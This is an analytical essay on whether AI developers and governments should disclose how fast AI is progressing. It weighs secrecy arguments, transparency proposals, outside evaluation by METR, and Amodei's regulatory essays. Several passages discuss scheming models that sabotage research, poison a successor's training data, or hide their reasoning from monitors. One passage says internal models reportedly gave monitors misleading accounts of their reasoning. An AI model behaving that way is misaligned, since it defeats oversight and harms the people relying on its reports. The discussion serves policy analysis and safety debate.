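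### Panic, markets and hasty laws

Some people think the public would make worse decisions if it knew more. Bostrom attributes this view to technocrats, who may worry that a wide debate about advanced AI would generate "more heat than light". They cite genetically modified food in Europe, a useful technology that they think might have met fewer obstacles if scientists and political elites had dominated the discussion. On this view, a company should tell selected officials and experts how fast it is progressing, but not the public.

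Bostrom also says that people who favour direct democracy would reply that the decisions are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may be looking after their own interests. The two sides disagree partly about who should decide, and better evidence about panic would not settle that. But the technocrats' case also depends on the factual claim that people respond badly to frank information, and they need to show that it is true.

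Critics think companies have more selfish reasons to fear the public's reaction. If people feared a catastrophe or losing their jobs, the government might shut a company down or force it to go slower. It might also nationalise the company, and the founders would lose control of their models. Bostrom gives some support to the idea that disclosure makes nationalisation more likely, since openness about capabilities would help a government see when and where to intervene.

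Events in 2026 make the fear of intervention easier to understand. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for national security reasons, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July, the government was ready to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). A company that has lost two products this way, even for a few weeks, might well hesitate to announce that its next model is much stronger. Yet Anthropic doesn't fit the critics' account neatly, because its chief executive has publicly asked for a legal speed limit.

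Someone could also fear government control for unselfish reasons, for example because they think a government would use powerful AI more dangerously than a company would. They might be right. But a company that hides its pace to prevent nationalisation is deciding whether to nationalise on behalf of everyone else, including the voters and legislators who would normally make that decision.

One argument for concealment is that sudden news of very fast progress could wipe out the value of companies whose work AI might replace. Withholding the news doesn't remove this danger and may make it worse. If time horizons double every 105 days, a report every 90 days would show a 1.8-fold rise each time, while a yearly report would show an 11-fold rise. Investors can adjust more gradually to the more frequent reports.

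If the pace of AI progress is kept secret, people who know it can trade with people who don't. Bostrom calls this an information asymmetry hazard and illustrates it with used cars. Only the sellers know which cars are bad, so buyers offer low prices for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. He says that when the danger comes from some people having only part of the information, the best remedy may be to give them more.

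Similar reasoning applies to hasty laws. Legislators who suddenly learned that the pace of AI progress had doubled might pass a crude ban within weeks, but they would be less likely to if they had watched the pace rise for a year and had time to take advice. Hiding the pace prevents a hasty law only if it stays hidden until the danger has passed or someone has prepared a better law, and it is hard to prepare a law in public for a problem the public doesn't know about.

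### Early figures that may be wrong

A company might also hold back an estimate because it doubts the estimate is accurate. This is a more respectable reason than fear of regulation, and companies had good grounds for such doubts in 2026. In April, Anthropic's data gave a speed-up of either 1.9 or 4.3, depending on the starting point. Anyone who published the higher figure could have caused needless alarm and found it harder to get people's attention later.

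Staff surveys are no more reliable. METR criticized the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for, among other things, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. But neither METR nor Anthropic gave uncertainty as the reason for removing evidence from the November assessment.

The obvious answer to imprecision is to publish the estimate with its range, as METR did in November. Bot Mutiny gives that range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Without a published estimate, most people will assume that progress is continuing at its old rate, which amounts to an estimate of 1. That is below METR's whole range, and even below the 1.1 that METR got from its most conservative choice of analysis. Waiting for a precise figure would have left the public with a number that METR had good reason to think was too low.

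Caution can mislead people too, as METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report suggested. Companies that publish only what they are sure of will tend to report an acceleration late, because confirming one takes several measurements.

A better version of the argument concerns how people inside a company talk to each other. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. Researchers at an AI company might likewise stop offering rough guesses if every guess could end up in a newspaper. That would be a loss, because rough guesses are often the first sign that something has changed. But this argument applies only to publishing internal messages and drafts. A company could keep those private and still publish a considered estimate every few months, with a note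 of how much its researchers disagree.

### Why a government might classify the pace

Governments have some reasons for secrecy that companies don't. A government tester may learn how several companies compare, and so know more about a country's overall lead than any one company does. Its results may show that a model can exploit unrepaired weaknesses in banks or power stations. If it publishes its test questions, developers can train models on them and spoil the test. Companies might also decline to volunteer their best models for testing if they expect the results to become public.

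These are good reasons to withhold test questions, unrepaired weaknesses and, for a while, results that identify a particular company, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the overall trend. A tester could combine the results of several companies and report that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had doubled in six months. Such a report would not tell anyone which systems to attack. The main reason to hide the trend is the fear that a hostile state would act on it, and the objections already described apply to that fear.

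The law limits what governments can classify. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, covers information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Scientific and technological matters can qualify if they relate to national security, but the order forbids officials to classify something merely to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A government tester's estimate of the pace of AI progress could therefore qualify more easily than a company's private benchmark scores, unless a contract or joint project brought those scores under government control. The Atomic Energy Act goes further for nuclear weapons, restricting information about their design even if a private researcher works it out independently.

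Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures about security, defence or international relations. Export controls instead restrict who may receive a technology. The American order in June cut off access to two models, but such an order doesn't make an estimate of the pace of AI progress a state secret.

#### The American tester

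A government can also keep the pace from the public without classifying anything, by telling its testers to stop publishing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a Wall Street Journal report from June that the administration had told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but by November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) had also reported that the body had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

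The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. If people who might be embarrassed by a test result can influence whether it is published, outsiders have less reason to accept "national security" as the reason for withholding it.

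The administration has been secretive about both how it tests models and the results. On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House still had not published the framework. Keeping the tests secret is different from concealing the pace of progress, but it makes the pace harder to judge. Even if officials announced that a model had passed, people who didn't know the test couldn't tell whether that model was much stronger than the last one.

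The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for documents on the government's AI testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Marcus accepts that the government is regulating AI through the framework, but objects that almost nobody knows what it contains. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, even though the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

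*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same objection applies to a government's assurance that it is watching the pace of AI progress. Officials may have excellent measurements and good reasons for hiding them, but they may also have poor measurements or none, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

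#### The British tester

Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open about trends. In December 2025, its Frontier AI Trends Report estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute published this measure of the pace of progress in one of the most sensitive areas of AI without revealing how any company had trained its models.

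The British government says less about individual unreleased models, as it showed in its answer to David Reed about Anthropic's reported pause. A government can thus keep a company's plans confidential and still tell the public how fast AI is improving.

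## The case for telling the public

People who want companies to disclose the pace of AI progress usually want them to disclose other things too. They think outsiders could then catch dangerous mistakes, stop a small group from taking too much power, or write better rules. A growth rate can show people that something is changing, but it isn't enough for most of this. Outsiders also need evidence to check a company's safety claims and access to test its models.

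### Too few people to catch a mistake

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to automate research and build stronger systems.

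In April 2025, he guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed. He gave no data for this, and the gap may be different now. If time horizons double every 105 days, a nine-month gap means the public is unaware of a sixfold rise.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that so few people would be left to check the system. He expects a few dozen to be responsible for determining whether it is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. They would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak.

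Kokotajlo compares the arguments he expects inside an AGI project to one in the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued about it and decided the test was safe. He expects the arguments in an AGI project to involve more speculation, because no known laws predict an AI system's goals the way physics predicts a rocket's path.

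A small team can fix ordinary failures as they show up. Kokotajlo worries more about failures that the AI system tries to hide. If the system is more capable than its supervisors and has wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking safety arguments and studying the models.

Telling the public could make hidden flaws easier to catch, because more people could look for them. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of spotting a flaw, 30 reviewers have a 45% chance of finding it between them, and 300 are almost certain to. This works only if the reviewers look in different places and have more to examine than the growth rate, which wouldn't reveal the flaw on its own.

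#### Power in a few hands

Kokotajlo's other argument applies even if the AI does exactly what its developers want. The few people in charge would then have unprecedented power, and he thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse it. For example, they might ask their AI systems how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

Telling the government wouldn't necessarily help. Kokotajlo predicts that a company would tell the president about its secret project partly to protect itself. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would probably treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

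Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build AGI, and someone who cut corners on safety might win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is wrong about rivals, much of his old objection to openness still stands.

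He suggested that chief executives promise not to build AGI in secret, and that companies take on these duties, some of them once their models reach an agreed score:

- Publish their best internal results on every important measure of capability.
- Give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.
- Publish a safety case, which is a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering the public, and keep it up to date.
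- Let employees criticise the safety case in public without getting approval first.

Kokotajlo didn't want companies to publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because terrorists could then run the model themselves. He accepted that his proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner and said he was less confident in the specific measures than in the general argument.

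A commenter on a forum copy of the essay objected that publicity wouldn't spread power, because whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, holds the power. The commenter argued that if the developers announced what they had, the US government could take over the project or subvert any democratic process they set up, and that nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity.

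Kokotajlo partly concedes this, since he expects the same small group to keep making the decisions after disclosure. He claims only that more people would join the discussion and that an extreme seizure of power would become less likely. That is plausible if legislators, courts or employees hear about the project while they can still stop it, but much less plausible if they hear only after the system has become too powerful.

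### Rules that begin at release

Public disclosure could also make up for a weakness in the law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies have to disclose very little about AI they develop and use internally, and that most of their obligations begin when they release a system. A company that never releases its best model may therefore avoid much of the scrutiny lawmakers intended for powerful AI.

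Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Charlotte Stix of the safety organisation Apollo Research raised this concern in a 2025 *TIME* article, *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*. They warned that AI development inside companies, often in private, is a serious threat to society.

Six months earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had set out the problem in detail. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Such a system may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to the company's computers, and the company may use it for especially sensitive work, such as AI research.

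Concealing AI progress could hide two dangers from the public. A company might unknowingly assign its research to a scheming AI system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and the system could gain access to more resources without anyone noticing. Or the AI could work as intended and speed up research so much that the company gained enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders knew.

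Outsiders can find problems in a public model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often make improvements when problems with released systems become visible, but that internal use doesn't bring the same public pressure. Yet how a company uses its internal models helps determine what its future public models can do.

The law may already cover AI models that companies use internally but haven't released. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could usually include more than public release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a regulator can't easily enforce even a well-written rule against a model it doesn't know about.

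Stix and colleagues propose that companies document a system's capabilities and safety tests before using it internally, and share that information with relevant government agencies and staff who have clearance. They don't ask companies to tell the public everything. They drew partly on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which also involve sharing safety-critical information with selected people.

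This is a strong argument for telling regulators, but a weaker argument for telling everyone else. Confidential reports may be enough if the regulator is competent and independent. Voters have a reason to want at least some of the information themselves if they can't judge whether the regulator meets that standard, as with the American testing body that has stopped publishing its results. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the White House helps keep the secret, is the extreme case.

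### Evidence that other scientists can check

Ajeya Cotra, who has seen at METR how companies share information with outside evaluators, bases her argument for openness on how science works. In September 2026, many people wanted outside groups to audit companies' safety policies and verify their promises to slow down. Cotra replied in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims were too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

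Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should mainly produce new evidence about the risk and publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

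Cotra expects this to help in several ways. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mostly from published work because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast than company employees do, could help set safety standards. It would also be easier to tell which evaluators did good work, and so harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

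METR has come close to this standard before. When it investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell much further short because METR had to ask readers to rely on its judgement.

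Cotra's point about how companies learn from each other also partly supports Anthropic's position. If competitors read public reports closely enough to copy a way of monitoring AI agents, they could also copy a way of speeding up research. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property, but this leaves open who should decide what to redact when the same evidence reveals both a risk and a way to speed up research.

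#### How outside evaluators work now

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) expresses frustration with both redaction and the limits on what METR could ask companies when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make, then write questions obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It couldn't ask a company to "describe your training process in detail", although the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

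A friend of Cotra compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking questions such as "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the companies' answers before METR got them.

For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations the group had missed. Secrecy was even tighter during METR's first exercise inside a company, when a single employee spent three weeks hiding its progress from his manager.

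These restrictions could weaken a report even if a company redacted nothing, because they affect which questions evaluators ask and how many people check the answers for mistakes. A company might follow every term of such an arrangement and still leave the public with a poor idea of how fast its AI was progressing.

### Making all AI research public

Cotra was responding to a much more ambitious proposal. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

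Plan A depends on "total research transparency". As Cotra explains it, everyone can see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs for new models. Anyone can also run the same experiments as the researchers. Customer data stays secret, and so do the weights, even from the researchers. If one country or company dislikes what another is doing, it can raise the matter and they might agree on a ban.

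In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave several reasons for going this far: safety research would improve, other people could see whether a company was doing something dangerous, and the public could find out exactly what values a company was putting into its AI systems. Cotra adds that it would be much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model that governments and armies might come to rely on.

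Openness would also make rules easier to enforce. Several AI companies have said they don't intend to put "too much" training pressure on the written reasoning their models produce, since this could teach the models to disguise their reasoning. An auditor would struggle to check such a vague promise. If researchers at competing companies could watch the training, they could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of the promise.

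Plan A would deliberately let other companies and countries catch up with the leader. Bostrom feared this outcome, arguing that sharing algorithms would leave the leader with no room to pause. Plan A tries to solve the problem with an enforceable agreement, so that nobody gains by rushing ahead. Without the agreement, publishing all research would probably produce the race Bostrom described, so someone can support transparency under Plan A without supporting the same transparency today.

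Cotra writes that Plan A would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who proposed Plan A put the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%.

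### Releasing the model before using it

Another proposal would give the public the model instead of the research behind it. In late November 2026, Amodei suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and notes that Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

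Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). It would forbid a company to use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time before release to add safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. They might also make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to speed up their work.

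Patel hopes the rule would alert the public and governments, help companies find alignment problems, and keep the leading company from gaining too much power. It might not slow progress much. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Both estimates come from AI Futures Project modelling, so they aren't independent. Patel's version could cause a longer delay, since the waiting period would start only after the company had prepared a public release.

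#### Why the gap may grow

Patel thinks a rule is necessary because companies will otherwise keep their best models further and further ahead of their public ones. Even if the gap stayed the same in months, it would grow in ability as progress sped up. But Patel also expects the number of months to rise, for several reasons:

- Releasing a model takes a lot of work, including safeguards, legal checks and training for tasks such as making slides, which doesn't help a company to build the next model.
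- New models may become unpopular as they begin to replace office workers, and each release could provoke the government.
- A company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

In the LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) quotes the figures Patel uses to support this. According to a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. In the letter, the firm also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

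These figures suggest that Anthropic depends less on serving customers than people might think. They don't show that its internal models are getting further ahead of its public ones, because staff could be doing most of this work with public models. Mills's report that staff have debated keeping frontier models internal is better evidence. But those debates may not lead to a decision to withhold the models, and a company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't.

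Others predicted a growing gap before Patel. In April 2025, Kokotajlo expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer than earlier advances, and Stix and colleagues thought companies might cut back on public releases to gain an advantage. Their reasons still seem good, but nobody has published measurements over time that would show whether the gap is growing. Companies could settle this by publishing the dates when each model became available to staff and to the public. METR has already seen the internal dates at Anthropic.

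#### Whether a model too dangerous to release is too dangerous to use

One objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company should then be even more reluctant to let them build their successors. If its monitors can't detect a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to detect a group of AI agents poisoning the next model's training data. Patel therefore claims that the problems a company must solve before public release are among those it must solve before using a model for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors.

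Misuse by outsiders and loss of control inside a company have different causes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

Suppose a model's safeguards stop all but one in 10,000 attempts at misuse. If people outside the company make 100,000 attempts a year, about ten will succeed. The few thousand vetted employees with access might make ten attempts, almost certainly without success. The company could reasonably refuse to release this model but still use it for research, provided it reliably did what its developers asked. A perfectly obedient model might even be especially dangerous if a terrorist got past its safeguards.

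A model might refuse every request about weapons and still sabotage its developer's research, so passing the tests for public release wouldn't show that it was safe to use for building a successor.

Patel's argument is much stronger when a company withholds a model because it can't control the model. This seems to be at least part of the problem at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Keeping such a model from customers doesn't remove that danger, and using it to build a more capable model could increase the danger. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons should therefore tell people whether it is worried about what users might do with the model, what the model itself might do, or both.

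AdamYedidia found Patel's essay persuasive overall, but doubted that a trouble-free public release would be strong evidence that a model was safe for recursive self-improvement. This doubt is reasonable because ordinary users don't give a model the chance to tamper with its successor's training, and a model that would do so could behave well until it got that chance. If the public version refused to do AI research, as Patel suggests it might, 90 days of use would reveal little about how the model would behave as an AI researcher.

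### What outsiders would learn about the pace

The proposals would give outsiders very different amounts of information:

| Proposal | What companies would share | What the public would learn about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 2025 measures | Internal scores, safety cases and monitored access to models | Most of it, once models reached the agreed score |
| Stix and colleagues | Capabilities and test results, with agencies and cleared staff | Whatever the agencies chose to publish |
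| Cotra's evidence transparency | As much as possible of the evidence behind risk assessments | The estimates and the reasons for them, where they affect risk |
| Plan A | All research, but not weights or customer data | Nearly everything, as it happened |
| Patel's release rule | The model itself, with safeguards | How capable each model was before it helped to build another |

Publishing dated internal scores would burden companies the least and would be enough to show how fast AI is progressing. However, outsiders would have to trust companies to test their best models promptly and report the results honestly.

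Patel's rule would reduce the need for that trust, because outsiders could run their own tests. But if companies made the public versions refuse AI research, METR and others couldn't measure the ability most likely to speed up AI progress, unless the companies also gave them access to the versions their own staff used.

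## Positions between secrecy and full disclosure

A company that won't publish everything can still publish how fast its models are improving while keeping the methods secret, tell officials in confidence, publish late, or let an outside evaluator look at everything and report the conclusions. Anthropic has tried using an outside evaluator, so that option's weaknesses are the best documented.

### Publishing the rate but not the methods

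Companies could tell the public how fast AI is improving without giving rivals any methods to copy. Bostrom's distinction between openness about capabilities and openness about algorithms supports this arrangement, and Kokotajlo proposes a version in which companies publish their best internal scores.

A company that measures its own progress can choose which result to publish. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and a company could publish either end of that range without saying anything false. It could reduce suspicion that it had picked a convenient figure by naming the index, the tasks and the starting date before it has the results, and then publishing whatever it finds. But models keep saturating the tests, and each time they do, someone has to choose a new measure.

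A rate alone is also a poor predictor of next year's pace, because it doesn't show why the pace changed. A company could state the cause ("mostly AI assistance") without revealing much, but outsiders couldn't verify the claim.

### Telling officials in confidence

Chan et al. and Stix et al. proposed versions of confidential disclosure, and the House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to disclose information confidentially. In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended that the government measure how far the leading American developers have automated their research, and prepare for the possibility of requiring them to report large training runs. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a broader METR proposal, which would cover models that a company never releases. Developers could share the most sensitive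 information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

The public would learn nothing directly and would benefit only if the officials understood what they read and acted on it, and neither is certain. Even after METR's specialists spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, their estimate still had a wide range. A committee with the same documents and no technical staff would probably rely on the company's own explanation of them.

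A legislator who has seen the figure also can't use it in a debate. Suppose she is convinced that the pace has doubled and proposes a speed limit. She can't tell her colleagues why, and the company's lobbyists can say in public that she has no evidence.

According to PulseAugur, METR acknowledges another drawback, which is that disclosure duties might give developers a reason not to discover risks. Similarly, a company that must report any acceleration in AI progress above a factor of two has an incentive to stop estimating the acceleration, unless the rule also requires the company to measure it.

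### Publishing after a delay

The argument for delaying disclosure is that most secrets lose their value over time. Once rivals have worked out a training method for themselves, the company that kept it secret loses little by publishing it. The US Federal Reserve announces its interest-rate decisions on the day it makes them, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. Similarly, an AI company could publish its rate of progress at once, the scores behind it after six months and the methods after two years.

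Delaying disclosure of the rate itself is much harder to defend. Someone whose information was six months old would assume Anthropic's old pace of about 15 index points a year and expect models to have gained 7.5 points since then. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, the models had gained 14.5. The seven-point error equals nearly six months of progress at the old rate. With a one-year delay, the error grows to 14 points, or about 11 months of progress.

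A company could instead publish a report whenever its best internal model scores 7.5 points higher than the last model it reported. That would mean a report every six months at the old pace and about every three months at the new one.

Long delays aren't technically necessary. METR looked at four companies between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report* and published it on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended. It published its assessment of Anthropic a week after finishing the work. Making a company publish when the delay expires is harder, since it will most want an extension when the news is most alarming.

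### Letting an evaluator see everything

METR once worked under much more restrictive terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it asked people not to say that it had "audited" the models.

The *Frontier Risk Report* was an improvement, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the final text. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself before approving the rest for use. METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. A company could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of its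 information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out.

By October, control over publication was openly disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day after the Reuters story. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

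Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything non-public, whether or not it was dangerous, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR says that its table of withheld evidence and remarks elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it could describe some only vaguely.

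In the same autumn, METR published a review under older, harsher terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By contrast, the document produced under the more generous terms was missing most of the key evidence.

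Differences in access probably explain this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw detailed data on training and computing power. An evaluator who sees more has more to leave out, so the share of a report left unredacted is a bad measure of how open a company has been.

#### What METR says it can't assure

METR wrote that it had not designed the spring pilot "to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and says this affected both the pilot's terms and its own smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a reader interested in the pace of progress would badly want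 to know whether one company was pulling ahead.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But even an evaluator with no financial stake needs the company to give it access. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Evaluators can also leak. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR (2026) also disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. A company could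 reasonably cite these incidents when deciding what to show an evaluator, but they don't justify redacting the published report, because the evaluator holds the information either way.

### What Amodei's essays would make companies publish

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays about slowing AI development, and both support more outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He didn't give a figure for the change, but METR published one eight weeks later.

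In the essay, Amodei proposes a three-step plan: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He also argues that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology.

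Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission in the same essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Two months later, METR's evaluators had seen far more than those reports contain, but Anthropic was still choosing what to omit from the published version.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay appeared on 30 November. In it, Amodei writes that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public improves society's oversight of AI, and he outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

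None of the five is a duty to publish how fast models are improving. In the passages that Lifland quotes, a company must complete a risk assessment whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, but it must publicly disclose only serious incidents, which do not include an acceleration in progress. The speed limit would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the agency enforcing it would need to know how much each model had improved. Citizens would learn this only if the agency, the evaluators or the company decided to tell them.

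This gives the public a narrower role than Amodei's own reasoning suggests. Explaining why Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025, he wrote that developers should disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents so that the public and scientists could see risks emerge, and that this evidence could then help in designing well-targeted laws. If AI research acceleration is now the main risk, developers should disclose evidence about it too.

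States might fill the gap. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that a leaked Anthropic draft bill would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

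The second essay also shows why the pace of progress matters for judging what companies voluntarily disclose. Anthropic revealed that it had delayed a training run. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay to such a run, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the estimate is probably a little low. Someone who knows about the delay but not the pace of the remaining research can't estimate how much the delay postpones those capabilities.

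### One finding under four arrangements

Suppose a company discovers that its pace has doubled, give or take a good deal, and that AI assistance is the main cause.

| Arrangement | What a citizen knows | What a legislator knows | What a rival knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate but not methods | The pace has doubled, by the company's own measure | The same | The same |
| In confidence | Nothing | The rate and whatever evidence the company hands over, none of it quotable | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
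| After six months | That the pace doubled half a year ago | The same | The same, too late to react to the first months |
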